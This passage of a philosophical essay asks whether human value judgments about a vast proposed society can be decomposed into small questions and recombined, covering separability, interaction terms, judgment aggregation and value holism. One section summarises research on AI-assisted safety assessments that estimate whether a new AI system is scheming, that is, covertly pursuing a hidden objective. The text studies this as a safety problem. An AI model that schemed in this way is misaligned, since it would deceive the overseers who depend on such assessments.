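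We can't conclude that B was the wrong choice. People working alone, who hadn't seen the earlier conversation, agreed with the original user on only 46.1 percent of all the questions of this type in the test set, no better than chance. But the subtasks seem to have changed which reply people preferred without giving them any new facts about either one.

The study suggests asking people for their own judgment before showing them the model's, or showing them evidence without the model's verdict. Either would probably help a reader who can form an opinion about the repairer's life from five pages. But she has no opinion to record first about the condition that no human has been in, so whatever the AI tells her may decide her answer.

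## Combining the answers into one verdict

Even if readers answer all 5 million leaf questions about the proposed society well, someone still has to turn the answers into a verdict. This takes a combination rule, which maps any set of answers about the parts to an answer about the whole. Podlaskowski's combination problem was about keeping known steps in order, but for a society we first have to find the rule.

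The obvious one is to give each part a score and add the scores:

V = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

V is the value of the option, and v₁ to vₙ are the values of its n parts. People combine values in a similar way whenever they list pros and cons and give each a number. This method fits only people whose preferences have a particular structure, so it is less neutral than it looks.

### When a sum is legitimate

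A person's preferences are separable if her preferences about some parts never depend on what the other parts are like. For example, a woman might want the minds to settle disputes in court rather than by duel, no matter how they repair their machines. If adding up scores for the parts always ranks the options as she does, her preferences must be separable, because any parts that two options share add the same amount to both totals and can't affect which one ranks higher.

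Separability has to hold for groups of parts as well as for single parts. The woman may always want the minds to have longer lives and more free time. But the number of years she would give up for an extra free hour a day may depend on whether the minds have friends to spend it with. In that case, no sum of separate scores for the parts can match her preferences.

Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved that separability is also sufficient when at least three parts matter, given some technical conditions. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, set out one version of these conditions. In plain words:

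- The person can compare any two options, and if she ranks x above y and y above z, she ranks x above z.
- Every part makes a difference to her in at least some case.
- She can make up exactly for a change in one part by changing another.
- No part is infinitely more important than another. If equal improvements in one part could go on forever, they would eventually outweigh any loss elsewhere.
- She can rank every combination of the parts, including combinations that could never exist.

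With only two parts, her trade-offs also have to pass a further consistency test.

Someone who would not accept slavery for any amount of comfort already breaks the fourth condition. The last condition is also demanding, because nobody can imagine even the actual society, let alone one that combines half of its pages with half of another's. Abdellaoui and Gonzales note that people can often imagine options that are impossible in the real world, but this is true of things like cars and computers.

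When the conditions hold, the scores can come from the person herself. Suppose the woman thinks that ten years of life with two friends is as good for a mind as 14 years with one friend, and that 14 years with two friends is as good as 20 years with one. Then going from ten years to 14 is worth as much to her as a second friend, and so is going from 14 to 20. If ten years gets a score of 0 and 14 years a score of 1, then 20 years gets a 2. Abdellaoui and Gonzales show that continuing in this way gives scores for every part, and that only the zero point for each part and the unit they all share are arbitrary. This is a much better way to get a combination rule than an engineer's guess, since it requires only comparisons between small cases.

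But the method assumes separability, which is hard to check directly. With n parts, there are 2ⁿ − 2 groups to check, leaving out the empty group and the full set. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, describes a theorem that W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 and that greatly reduces this number. If two overlapping groups are each separable from everything else, then so are their union, their overlap, and whatever is in one group but not the other. So if we put the parts in a row, we only have to check each pair of neighbours. For 5 million parts, this takes 4,999,999 checks, while the number of checks needed to cover every group has about 1.5 million digits.

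Each check is still too large for a person. She would have to confirm that her preferences about two parts would stay the same whatever the other 4,999,998 parts were like. She can try a few small backgrounds and find no change, but that doesn't show that her preferences would stay the same against backgrounds she can't take in, so the finitude problem remains.

### Cases that no sum fits

Suppose only two facts about the society matter to the woman. The minds are either equals or divided into owners and servants, and their thoughts are either private or open for others to read. She rates the four possible societies from 0 to 10.

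| | Private thoughts | Open thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | 7 | 9 |
| Owners and servants | 4 | 1 |

She thinks that open thoughts bring equals closer together but take away a servant's last protection. Opening the minds' thoughts therefore adds 2 points to the society of equals and subtracts 3 from the society of owners and servants. If each total were a sum of separate scores for the parts, opening the thoughts would have to change both totals by the same amount. Other numbers wouldn't help as long as she ranks the societies in this order, because open thoughts would have to score both higher and lower than private ones. A leaf reader who sees only the page about thoughts therefore can't give a correct score.

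*Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) gives a subtler example, in which doing better in one part never makes the result worse. Students take French, English, maths and physics. They pass the year if they reach the required mark in at least one language and at least one science. Suppose we try to express this rule by giving each course a weight and passing students if the courses in which they reached the required mark have a total weight of at least T.

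French and maths are enough, and so are French and physics, English and maths, and English and physics, so each of these four pairs must weigh at least T. Together the pairs weigh at least 4T and contain every course twice, so the four courses must weigh at least 2T. But French and English are not enough, and neither are maths and physics, so each of these two pairs must weigh less than T and the four courses must weigh less than 2T. No weights can satisfy both requirements.

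Many sensible demands on a society have the same form. For example, the woman might want at least one safeguard against the abuse of power and at least one against poverty, and she might not accept two of one kind in place of one of each.

### The price of interaction terms

The usual repair is to add a term for the combination. For the society with open or private thoughts, let a be 1 if the minds are equals and 0 if they are not, and let b be 1 if their thoughts are open and 0 if they are private. This formula gives all four of the woman's ratings:

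V = 4 + 3a − 3b + 5ab

The term 5ab is an interaction term, which counts only when the minds are equals and their thoughts are open. Ersek Uyanık fixes the pass rule the same way. Each course gets a weight of 1/6, each combination of a language and a science adds 1/12, and the pass mark is 5/12. One language and one science then give 5/12, while two languages give 4/12.

Three or more parts can also interact in a way that no pair of them does. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups of n parts, and each group may need its own term.

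| Parts | Pairs | Non-empty groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,023 |
| 40 | 780 | 1,099,511,627,775 |

At one minute per group, a person could review every group that can be formed from ten parts in 17 hours. With forty parts, it would take about two million years.

Even unlimited time wouldn't solve the problem, because to find the term for a group, we need the woman's verdict on the whole group, from which we subtract the smaller terms. In the example, she rates equals with open thoughts at 9, the smaller terms give 4 + 3 − 3 = 4, and the interaction term is the remaining 5. To find the term for a group of 40 parts, she would have to judge all 40 together, so small judgments can't provide the terms for groups that are too large for her to take in. And if we include a term for every group, the formula can fit any set of verdicts, so it predicts nothing about options she hasn't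 judged.

The repair is therefore useful only if the terms for large groups are zero or close to zero. Ersek Uyanık counted how often this happens among all possible pass/fail rules in which meeting more criteria never turns a pass into a fail.

| Criteria | Possible rules | Weights are enough | Pairs needed | Triples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 168 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
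| 5 | 7,581 | 43.4% | 56.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 7,828,354 | 3.1% | 95.0% | 1.9% |

For six criteria, plain weights are rarely enough, but weights and pairs together nearly always are. Ersek Uyanık expects larger groups of criteria to matter more as the number of criteria grows, but seven were already too many to check this way. The table also counts every possible rule equally, though people's values aren't random. It therefore shows how much a weighted sum leaves out, but not how often people need more than pairs.

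Knowing how the parts are organized gives a better reason to ignore most groups. If 40 parts fall into eight sets of five, and parts interact only within their own set, then 8 × 31 = 248 terms are enough. A designer could defend that assumption for cause and effect, since two towns that have no contact can't harm each other. It is harder to defend for values, because the woman may object to one town being rich and the other poor even if neither town ever learns of the other.

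There is also a cheaper formula, in which a single number k controls every interaction:

1 + kV = (1 + kw₁v₁)(1 + kw₂v₂) … (1 + kwₙvₙ)

Each part has a weight w, and k follows from the weights, so 40 parts need only 40 weights. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who wrote the standard textbook on such methods in 1976, suggested using only this form or a plain sum when there are four or more parts. But this form requires all the parts to interact in the same direction. Every part makes the others more valuable if k is positive and less valuable if k is negative. The woman's view of open thoughts doesn't fit, because she considers them good in one setting and bad in the other.

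### Two rules that agree about every village

Suppose the woman can take in a village of up to 1,000 minds but nothing larger. She accepts villages where everyone is free and rejects any village with even one slave. Two rules could explain this:

- Weighing rule: count 1 for each free mind and −1,000 for each slave, and accept if the total is above zero.
- Veto rule: accept only if there are no slaves.

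In a village of 1,000 minds with one slave, the total is 999 − 1,000 = −1, so the village fails under the weighing rule too. With fewer free minds or more slaves, the total is even lower. The two rules therefore agree about every village she will ever be able to judge. But in a society of ten million minds, 5,000 of them slaves, the total is 9,995,000 − 5,000,000 = 4,995,000, so the society is acceptable under the weighing rule but still unacceptable under the veto rule.

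Thoughtful people hold views like each of these, whereas nobody believes in quus. Which rule the woman's judgments express is therefore a real question, though only a sceptic would ask it about addition.

More detailed questions would help, such as whether she would accept a village of 1,000 free minds if there were a one-in-10,000 chance that one of them would become a slave. If she refuses, the weighing rule with these numbers probably doesn't describe her, because the risk subtracts only about a tenth of a point on average. If she accepts, she might still refuse 5,000 actual slaves, since many people take risks with a few lives that they would never sacrifice for certain. Ruling out one rival rule always leaves others, such as one that switches from veto to weighing at a million minds.

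Rival rules can also cause trouble when they give the same verdict on every possible case of one kind, because their scores may still differ. Ersek Uyanık gives a second set of weights for the pass rule, in which each course is worth 1/3, 1/6 is subtracted for passing both languages and another 1/6 for passing both sciences, and the pass mark is 7/12. The same students pass under both sets of weights. But the weights matter if someone higher up in a tree adds the students' scores to compare two classes. One class has a single student who passed every course, and she scores 1 under either set. The other has four students who passed only French, and together they score 2/3 under the original weights and 4/3 under the alternative. The first class therefore ranks higher under the original weights, and the second ranks higher under the alternative.

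Simplicity does not clearly settle such choices, because it is not obvious which rule is simpler. The veto rule is shorter, but the weighing rule needs only counting and has no absolute prohibitions. Kripke also had a more basic objection to using simplicity to choose between plus and quus. Simplicity can help us decide which of two hypotheses about a fact is more likely, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact. To use simplicity here, we have to assume either that the woman's values already extend to large societies and tend to be simple, or that simplicity itself helps determine what her values are. The second assumption gives up the idea that her dispositions alone determine her values.

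Asking her is more promising. Each rule fits in a sentence, so she can read both, and someone can show her where they differ. She doesn't need 50 million pages to say whether 5,000 slaves among ten million minds are too many. This is probably the best way to choose between rules that people have thought of, but it doesn't exclude rules that nobody has thought of. It also assumes that her answer to one sentence counts as a verdict on the society it describes, and that what she means by "slave" is already clear for minds of a new kind. The second assumption raises Kripke's original question about words again.

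### When copies of one person outvote themselves

Even with an agreed rule, the verdict can depend on whether people vote before or after combining their answers. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) give the example of three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure at work. Each employee thinks the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore passes by two votes to one, which would justify the sacrifice, although all three employees oppose it.

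Employees may disagree because they have different values, but copies of a single person can also disagree. Suppose three copies of the woman, all with the same values, read about the society. They agree that the society is acceptable if and only if the minds can leave freely and their work is bearable. Two of them misread a page.

| | Free to leave? | Bearable work? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
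| Copy 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy 2 | yes | no | no |
| Copy 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the copies vote on each condition and someone then applies the rule, the combined verdict is to accept the society, even though two of the three copies reject it. List and Pettit call this conflict the discursive dilemma. The verdict also depends on how someone splits the question. If a single leaf question had asked whether the minds are free to leave and have bearable work, the copies would have rejected the society by two votes to one without any of them changing her mind.

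It is tempting to conclude that voting on the conditions is a mistake, but for copies who differ only because of random slips it is often the better method. Suppose each copy is right about each condition 80 percent of the time, independently of everything else. The chance that three copies reach the right verdict is then:

| What is true | Voting on the conditions | Voting on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
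| Both conditions hold | 80% | 70% |
| Only one holds | 91% | 93% |
| Neither holds | 98.9% | 99.5% |

The difference grows with the number of conditions. If there are ten and each copy is right about each one 90 percent of the time, a single copy has a 35 percent chance of judging all ten correctly. When all ten conditions hold, three copies accept the society 75 percent of the time if they vote on each condition, but only 28 percent of the time if they vote on the verdict. So most copies may reject a verdict that they would all reach if none of them made a mistake.

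This defence works only if the copies reject the society because they made a mistake about one of the conditions. If two copies reject it because they noticed something that no condition mentions, a vote on the conditions ignores what they noticed.

List and Pettit also proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered methods that accept any consistent judgments from voters, count all voters equally, and decide every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. Every such method sometimes produces group judgments that are inconsistent, leave a question open, or omit a conclusion that follows from the others.

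Each way to avoid this problem has a drawback. Voting only on the conditions gives them priority over the verdict, although the woman may be surer that the society is terrible than that its work is bearable. Someone also has to decide what counts as a condition. Letting one copy decide everything keeps the judgments consistent, but nobody corrects her mistakes. The group could also accept only answers that get more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, where k is the number of questions. For three questions, all three copies would have to agree. For 1,000 questions, more than 99.9 percent of the voters would have to agree, so most questions would probably remain undecided.

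Majority voting is safe when we can line up the voters so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. With an odd number of voters, the majority then always agrees with the voter in the middle. Copies that differ only in strictness might form such a line, but copies that make random mistakes usually won't.

### Answers that are wrong together

Errors in different answers are not always independent. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when answers share the same errors. They consider plans to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. That research would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

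Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate or amplification can produce a reliable assessment, partly because some subtasks still need judgment. For example, someone may have to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, and experts may disagree. They accept that splitting is useful if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research. Their other reason is that the subtasks produce uncertain answers with correlated errors, which existing methods can't combine satisfactorily.

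Their main example is a set of ten papers, each of which provides evidence that a new AI is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the evidence is strong. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and an error in that theory would undermine all ten. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the risk of scheming starts at 50 percent and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers bring the risk down to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are worthless and the risk is still 50 percent. The overall risk is then about 5 percent, roughly 50 times as high.

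Checking the papers in pairs might not reveal the problem because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a group can be dependent even if no two of its members are. For example, suppose three reports are each right or wrong with equal chance, but the number of wrong reports is always even. Knowing whether one report is right doesn't help us predict whether either of the others is, but if we know about two of them, we can work out the third.

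Their criticism of existing methods may be slightly too strong. Prover-estimator debate, which the paper's co-author Geoffrey Irving also helped develop, has an estimator that can already specify how the errors within a single split are related. But a shared theory could affect papers in every branch of a tree.

The point about judgment largely applies to values, since a leaf question such as whether a mind has a good life is also a matter of judgment, but the point about correlation applies only in part. The ten papers are all evidence for one claim, while the lives of ten million minds can each be good or bad separately. Suppose every leaf reader is 90 percent sure that the minds on her pages have good lives, and her only doubt is whether such minds feel anything at all. All the readers share this doubt, so there is a 90 percent chance of ten million good lives and a 10 percent chance of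 none. If their doubts were independent, there would almost certainly be about nine million good lives. The expected number is nine million in both cases, so the correlation makes no difference to someone who simply adds up expected values, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to be sure of not creating a worthless society.

Under a veto rule, ignoring correlation between leaves can make a society look worse than it is. If each of 5 million leaves has an independent one-in-a-million chance of hiding a slave, the chance that the society has at least one is 99.3 percent. If all the leaves depend on the same fact, such as whether the designers meant "released" as freed or as deleted, the chance is one in a million.

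Bowkis and colleagues also count the shared biases of human reviewers as a source of correlated error. This is clearly right for factual questions. But if every copy of the woman dislikes open thoughts, the dislike may be one of her values. On a dispositional theory of value, we can't call it an error just because all the copies have it.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss several remedies:

- Researchers could draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which conclusions depend on which assumptions, with a probability for each link.
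- An AI could pick out a few key papers, so that there is less to combine, though people would then have to trust its choice.
- An AI could replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain what researchers learned from it. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how good they are.
- Researchers could test AI agents on sets of related events whose outcomes are already known.

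A belief network would help with the facts about the society, because the readers could record once that everything depends on whether the minds have feelings, instead of each guessing separately. Replacing the 50 million pages with a few new ones is less promising, because a second AI could predict every leaf answer from the new pages without showing how to combine the answers. Tests on known outcomes would have to use options small enough for a person to judge as a whole, so that researchers could compare their verdict with the assembled one.

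## The objection that value belongs to the whole

The woman who has to decide about the society might accept every score and rule behind an assembled verdict and still complain that nobody has judged the society. She cares about what it would be like as a whole, but the 5 million readers each judged only two minds. Philosophers who would agree with her are holists about value, which in the broad sense used here means they deny that we can find the value of a whole by adding up the values its parts have on their own.

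Her complaint becomes an argument if we spell out four premises:

- Values attach to whole outcomes.
- Every judgment in a decomposition is about a part.
- No way of combining judgments about parts is sure to give the value of the whole.
- She has a verdict on the whole, or would have one if she considered it.

If all four are true, the assembled verdict need not match any that she holds or would hold. A defender of decomposition has to deny at least one of them. Nobody can test these claims on a society of ten million minds, so philosophers have mostly argued from cases small enough for anyone to judge.

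### Moore's organic unities

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the classic example in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought that a beautiful object nobody is aware of has little value, and perhaps none. Consciousness doesn't have much value by itself either, since being conscious of a dull object often has little value even when nothing is wrong with the object. But he thought being conscious of a beautiful object is very valuable. Moore called this kind of whole organic, and wrote that its value "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts".

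Adding something bad can also improve a whole. In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) describes Moore's example of punishment. A crime is bad and so is the criminal's suffering in prison, but Moore thought the two together may be less bad than the crime alone. In the proposed society, a reader whose pages cover only the prisoner would report the suffering and nothing that offsets it.

Moore also insisted that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. He said that inferring that a part is valuable because the whole is valuable is like inferring that each of two stones is two. He tested a thing's value by asking how good it would be if it existed completely alone. A leaf reader does something close to this, since she judges her pages without seeing the rest. So on Moore's view the leaf readers could all answer correctly, and the mistake would come when someone added up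 their answers.

### Pleasure in another's pain

Suppose John takes pleasure in Mary's pain. Pleasure seems good in itself, but most people think John's pleasure makes things worse. Moore and the philosopher Jonathan Dancy can agree that it does but disagree about what exactly is bad.

For Moore, John's pleasure is good, but it belongs to a larger whole, pleasure at suffering, which is bad. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of his book, he used "mixed evils" for bad wholes that have something good as an essential part. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, argued that even the intrinsic value of a part can change with its context. On this view, John's pleasure is not good, although the same pleasure at a joke would be.

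*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (Zimmerman, 2015) illustrates Moore's view with made-up numbers. The table adds what Dancy could say about the same case.

| | John's pleasure | Added for the combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | +5 | −15 | −10 |
| Dancy | −10 | 0 | −10 |

Mary's pain is a further evil on both views. The table leaves it out because John may only be imagining it.

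Dancy's account is closer to how people talk about such cases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* raises the question of why John's pleasure becomes bad because of Mary's pain, rather than Mary's pain becoming worse because John enjoys it. Moore doesn't have to choose, because he puts the badness in the combination. Campbell Brown defended Moore in *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007). If parts keep their values everywhere and wholes are always sums, no example like John's is possible, which Brown considers absurd. Moore rejects the assumption about sums, while Dancy rejects the one about fixed values. Brown prefers to keep fixed values because each thing then needs only one value, rather than one for each context. Brown and Dancy also both appeal to a link between values and reasons for action, and each thinks it favours his own side.

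The choice makes no difference to the total. Thomas Hurka showed in 1998 that the two accounts can always agree about the overall value of a situation. It is easy to see why. Let v₁ to vₙ be the values that the parts would have alone, d₁ to dₙ the values they have in this context, and h the extra value of the combination. Then:

Moore: V = v₁ + … + vₙ + h
Dancy: V = d₁ + … + dₙ

We can turn Dancy's account into Moore's by setting h equal to the total change in the parts' values, (d₁ − v₁) + … + (dₙ − vₙ). Dividing h among the parts in any way turns Moore's account into Dancy's.

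Someone designing a decomposition therefore doesn't have to settle the dispute, but everyone in the tree has to follow the same account. Suppose John's reader follows Dancy, allows for the cruelty and reports −10. If the person above her follows Moore and subtracts 15 for the combination, the total is −25 and the cruelty counts twice. Now suppose the reader learns only that John is pleased and reports +5. If the person above her assumes she allowed for the context, he will pass on +5, and the cruelty counts as a benefit.

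Hurka's result also doesn't help anyone find a total they don't already know. The −15, like an interaction term, comes from judging the whole first, and nobody can judge a whole made up of ten million minds.

### One change at a time

An easy way to score a feature is to compare two cases that differ only in that feature. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticized moral philosophers for relying on such comparisons. In the best-known one, published in 1975, James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that this holds for euthanasia too.

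Kagan objected that a feature which makes no difference in one setting may make a large difference in another. Someone designing leaf questions would overlook this if they scored open thoughts by comparing two societies of equals, because the woman likes open thoughts among equals but not where some minds own others.

### A life and its moments

David Velleman made a similar point about time in his 1991 essay *Well-Being and Time*. He compares two lives. In one, a deprived childhood and years of struggle lead to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. In the other, a blissful childhood and early triumphs give way to disaster and a miserable old age. Velleman thinks most people would prefer the life that improves, even if every moment in one life had an equally good moment in the other.

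Velleman explains this by saying that later events change what earlier ones meant, though not how good they were at the time. He doesn't think later years count for more. A politician who knew only that he would have ten years of success might not care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties, but he would care a great deal whether they came as the culmination of a long struggle or just before a collapse. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage affect a life differently if they become the foundation of a happy marriage than if they end in divorce and a happy second marriage, even if every day is equally pleasant either way.

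There are good replies to the first example, but the marriage example is harder to explain away. Heathwood notes that an upward trend is usually useful in other ways, which may explain why people prefer it. In *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, Raibley reports that Ben Bradley, discussing a related case, suspects that people confuse a good story with a good life. Raibley also describes Dale Dorsey's observation that nobody seems to think the pleasures of a weekend are worth more if they come on Sunday. This counts against any general preference for later goods, but less against Velleman, because a weekend rarely contains a struggle that could prove worthwhile.

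Even if Velleman is right, a good split can avoid much of the problem. A leaf reader who gets all the pages about one mind could see a whole life and notice whether its hardships led to anything worthwhile. If an AI had arranged the same facts by year, no leaf reader could see this. But the society's own history may also span many centuries, too long for anyone to read in full.

### Treating relations as parts

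A defender of decomposition can reply that these examples just leave out a part. Besides John's pleasure and Mary's pain, we should also judge the relation between them, which is that he enjoys her pain. On this view, judgments of the parts do settle the value of the whole, because a complete list of parts includes the relations.

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought it unfair to count the relation between a whole's elements as another element. Zimmerman answers that a relation can't be part of an object such as a table, but an instance of the relation might be part of a situation. Their disagreement hardly matters for judging an option by breaking it into parts, because a reader can answer "Does John enjoy Mary's pain?" whether or not the question is about a part in the strict sense.

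Asking about the right relation can even make a simple sum work again. In *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020), Brown uses an example inspired by Kant, in which happiness is good for a virtuous person to have but bad for a vicious one. He gives these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

No separate scores for virtue and happiness fit the table, since happiness adds 2 in one row and takes away 2 in the other. But all four values fit if we give 4 points when the person is virtuous and 2 when she gets what she deserves. Graham Oddie, who suggested describing the case this way, also showed that the method doesn't always work. If the combination of virtue and happiness has value and the other three cases have none, no two yes-or-no questions have scores that add up correctly.

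Brown goes further and proves that we can write any values for whole situations as sums of the values of their parts, if we can choose the parts freely. Suppose there are only three possible societies, A, B and C, and the woman values them at 9, 4 and 1. We can give the statement "It isn't A" a value of −2, "It isn't B" a value of 3 and "It isn't C" a value of 6. If the society is A, the second and third statements are true, and their values add up to 3 + 6 = 9. If it is B, the sum is −2 + 6 = 4, and if it is C, the sum is −2 + 3 = 1.

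This makes it trivial to say that value is additive, but it doesn't help anyone judge a society. We worked out the values of the three statements from her verdicts on the three societies, and no reader could have said beforehand that "It isn't B" is worth 3. Brown's trick also doesn't work for parts that could exist by themselves. If a painting is good because its two halves contrast, neither half contains the contrast on its own. The minds in the society are more like halves of a painting than like Brown's statements, because any one of them could exist without the others.

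The more practical worry is that some relations involve everyone. Readers can handle many of these in small steps. Suppose they want to find out how unequal the society is. Each leaf reader rates her two lives, and everyone higher up passes on only the highest and lowest ratings they receive. The woman at the top then learns that the best life is rated 90 and the worst 20, and can judge that gap. So this reply is strong for any relation that someone can name and readers can check step by step. But the earlier problem with interaction terms remains, because there are far too many possible relations to ask about them all, and someone has to think of the ones that matter.

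### Weights that change with context

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy argued that the importance of one feature can depend on which others are present. He complained that philosophers treat a moral consideration like a kilogram of butter, which weighs the same whatever else is on the kitchen scale. In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) agrees with Dancy but still models reasons for action as weights on a scale. If his model also fits the value of outcomes, a rule can combine the values of the parts even when those values change with context.

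On Tucker's account, every reason has a default weight, which is its weight apart from any context. Features of the context can cancel that weight, create one where there was none, or make it larger or smaller. He calls the result the embedded weight. A promise normally counts in favour of keeping it, but if someone forced the promise out of you, its embedded weight may be zero. Once the context has fixed the embedded weights, you add them together to get the total.

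Suppose that helping Bert has a weight of 10 when he is the only person we can help, and so does helping Ernie. When we can help both, the total is 18 rather than 20. Tucker says that the weights still add, because each benefit reduces the other's weight to 9, and 9 + 9 = 18.

He also explains what to weigh, which is useful for writing leaf questions. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, yet a hot and rainy day may be less unpleasant for running than a hot and dry one. Heat and rain matter only because they make running miserable, so we should weigh the misery instead. We also shouldn't count the same harm twice, just as we wouldn't weigh a phone and then add the weight of its processor.

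A tree could follow the model in two passes. Leaf readers would report the default weight of what they find, along with any feature that might affect the weight of something else. People higher up would then adjust the weights before adding them.

The model works only if context affects weights in a limited number of ways. Tucker supports this requirement by comparing the weights of reasons to physical weight. A phone weighs less in space, but a few facts, such as its distance from the Earth, determine its weight. He concludes that reasons can't have weights if they depend on context in endless ways. But a follower of Dancy could accept this and conclude that reasons don't have weights in Tucker's sense. And even a finite list of relevant features could be much too long for anyone to check.

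The other difficulty is where the weights come from. Tucker infers the default weights from acts we already know to be permissible, by asking which weights would explain them. This is reasonable for a small case, and scientists often infer hidden quantities in the same way, but for large cases we have to extend a pattern. Every benefit might have a weight of 9 whenever there is more than one, so that ten million benefits total 90 million. Or the first benefit might add 10, the second 8, and each further one 80 percent as much as the one before, so that the total never goes above 50. Both patterns give 18 for Bert and Ernie. The woman could tell them apart by considering a hundred people, since the totals would be 900 and about 50. But, as with the weighing and veto rules, there would always be other patterns she couldn't rule out.

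### Finding the right units

Some philosophers doubt that organic unities exist. They think that value attaches to units smaller than the whole outcome, and that examples like John's seem puzzling only because we picked units that are too small.

Zimmerman says there is nothing to celebrate when John enjoys Mary's pain. In his view, "John is pleased" leaves out too much to be good, bad or neutral, since the pleasure could be innocent or cruel. He calls such states evaluatively inadequate. "John is pleased at Mary's pain" includes enough detail, and it is bad. "John is pleased at Mary's pain while smoking a cigar" includes more than enough, and we shouldn't count its badness again. We should add up only the states that have a value but whose parts have none, so there is no good part whose value disappears.

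Raibley describes a similar view of well-being held by the hedonist Fred Feldman. Feldman's units are states such as Jones being happy to degree 12 at noon on a certain day, and their value must never depend on what surrounds them. If undeserved happiness turns out to be worthless, then Jones's happiness is only part of a proper unit, which must also include whether he deserves it.

Zimmerman's account of malicious pleasure is quite convincing, but compassion is harder for him to explain. Suppose Jane is pained by Mary's pain, and her compassion is good. It seems right to welcome the compassion and still be sorry that Jane suffers, which suggests that her compassion is a good whole with a bad part. Zimmerman replies that the appropriateness of her feeling may be another part, good enough to outweigh her pain. He admits that he has no argument that the values always balance this way.

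He also doubts that the dispute matters much, because both sides usually agree about the value of the wholes. That is a fair point about John and Mary, but it doesn't apply to the society, because nobody knows the value of that whole.

For a decomposer, the important question is how large the units are. Zimmerman describes a range of views, from one on which every state has a value, however little it includes, to one on which only the entire world does. He suspects the truth lies in between, which still leaves a wide range of sizes. A leaf reader can judge a unit that consists of one life and the way others treat that person, because it fits on a few pages, but no leaf reader can judge a culture with a thousand years of history. Redescribing the units can therefore remove the paradox without making the society any easier to judge. Raibley notes that a holist could accept all of Feldman's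 framework and just say the units are very large.

### The person at the top

The woman at the top of the tree judges the whole society from a digest, so not every judgment in a decomposition is about a part. For some values, a digest may even be better than the details. If Velleman is right that the story of a life matters, someone who reads a one-page biography may judge the life better than someone who reads a detailed diary of a single week, because only the biography can show that the person's struggles paid off.

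Other values are lost in a summary. Heathwood mentions that an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. A person who read that the painting contains an ugly patch would probably expect the patch to make it less beautiful, and no written description would let her see why it improves the painting.

Zimmerman's idea makes the holist's answer to this reply more precise. A digest of the society might say that it contains ten million contented minds. Like "John is pleased", this leaves out what the feeling is about, so it may describe something that has no definite value. Brown proposes that a statement has enough detail if all the ways it could be true are equally good. The woman's fifty pages could be true of countless societies, some much better than others, so they lack enough detail and, strictly, the right response would be to give no verdict.

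She will probably give one anyway. Zimmerman distinguishes "John is pleased" from "John is just pleased", which describes a pleasure that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. It is easy to read the first as the second. Similarly, someone who reads about contented minds is likely to imagine an ordinary, harmless contentment and judge that instead.

The defender can reply that people judge everything from summaries. Nobody takes in every detail of a job, a city or a marriage before choosing it, and we don't say that such choices express no values. This is a good reply, but people who choose a city can usually visit it first and have known other cities, so they have some idea of what a short description leaves out.

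### Weak and strong holism

Weak holism is the claim that adding up separate scores for the parts cannot give the value of every whole. Strong holism is the further claim that no rule based on parts a person can judge can do so.

The examples from Moore, Dancy, Kagan and Velleman support weak holism. Zimmerman and Feldman resist it only by making the parts larger, so a designer who scored small parts separately would still go wrong. But decomposition can still work if weak holism is true, because a better rule can include questions about relations, let the weights change with the context, or use larger units. In each example, someone can say in a sentence what the sum left out, for instance that John's pleasure is cruel or that the struggle paid off.

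Strong holism is best stated as the claim that the person's judgments of things small enough to judge, including relations, digests and small complete societies, don't settle which rule for turning the leaf readers' reports into a verdict is right. The claim that no right rule exists is trivially false if every possible description has a right verdict. Leaf readers could copy out all 50 million pages word by word, and some rule would match each description with its verdict, though nobody would know that rule.

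For strong holism to be true, something about a large society would have to matter to the person judging it, or matter in itself, without showing up in any smaller case she could consider. A listener who could hear only two notes at a time could report every pair of neighbouring notes, and a clerk could write out the whole tune from her reports. But her reactions to the pairs would not reveal whether she would love the tune. The strong holist thinks that we are in the same position with societies of ten million minds. All the facts might reach the top of the tree, but the judge's response to them together would appear nowhere in it.

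No ordinary example can establish this objection. To convince us that a whole has a value its parts don't reveal, an example must be small enough for us to judge as a whole, and any example that small could also be a leaf question or a test case. Moore's observer, John and Mary, and Velleman's marriages are all small enough for this.

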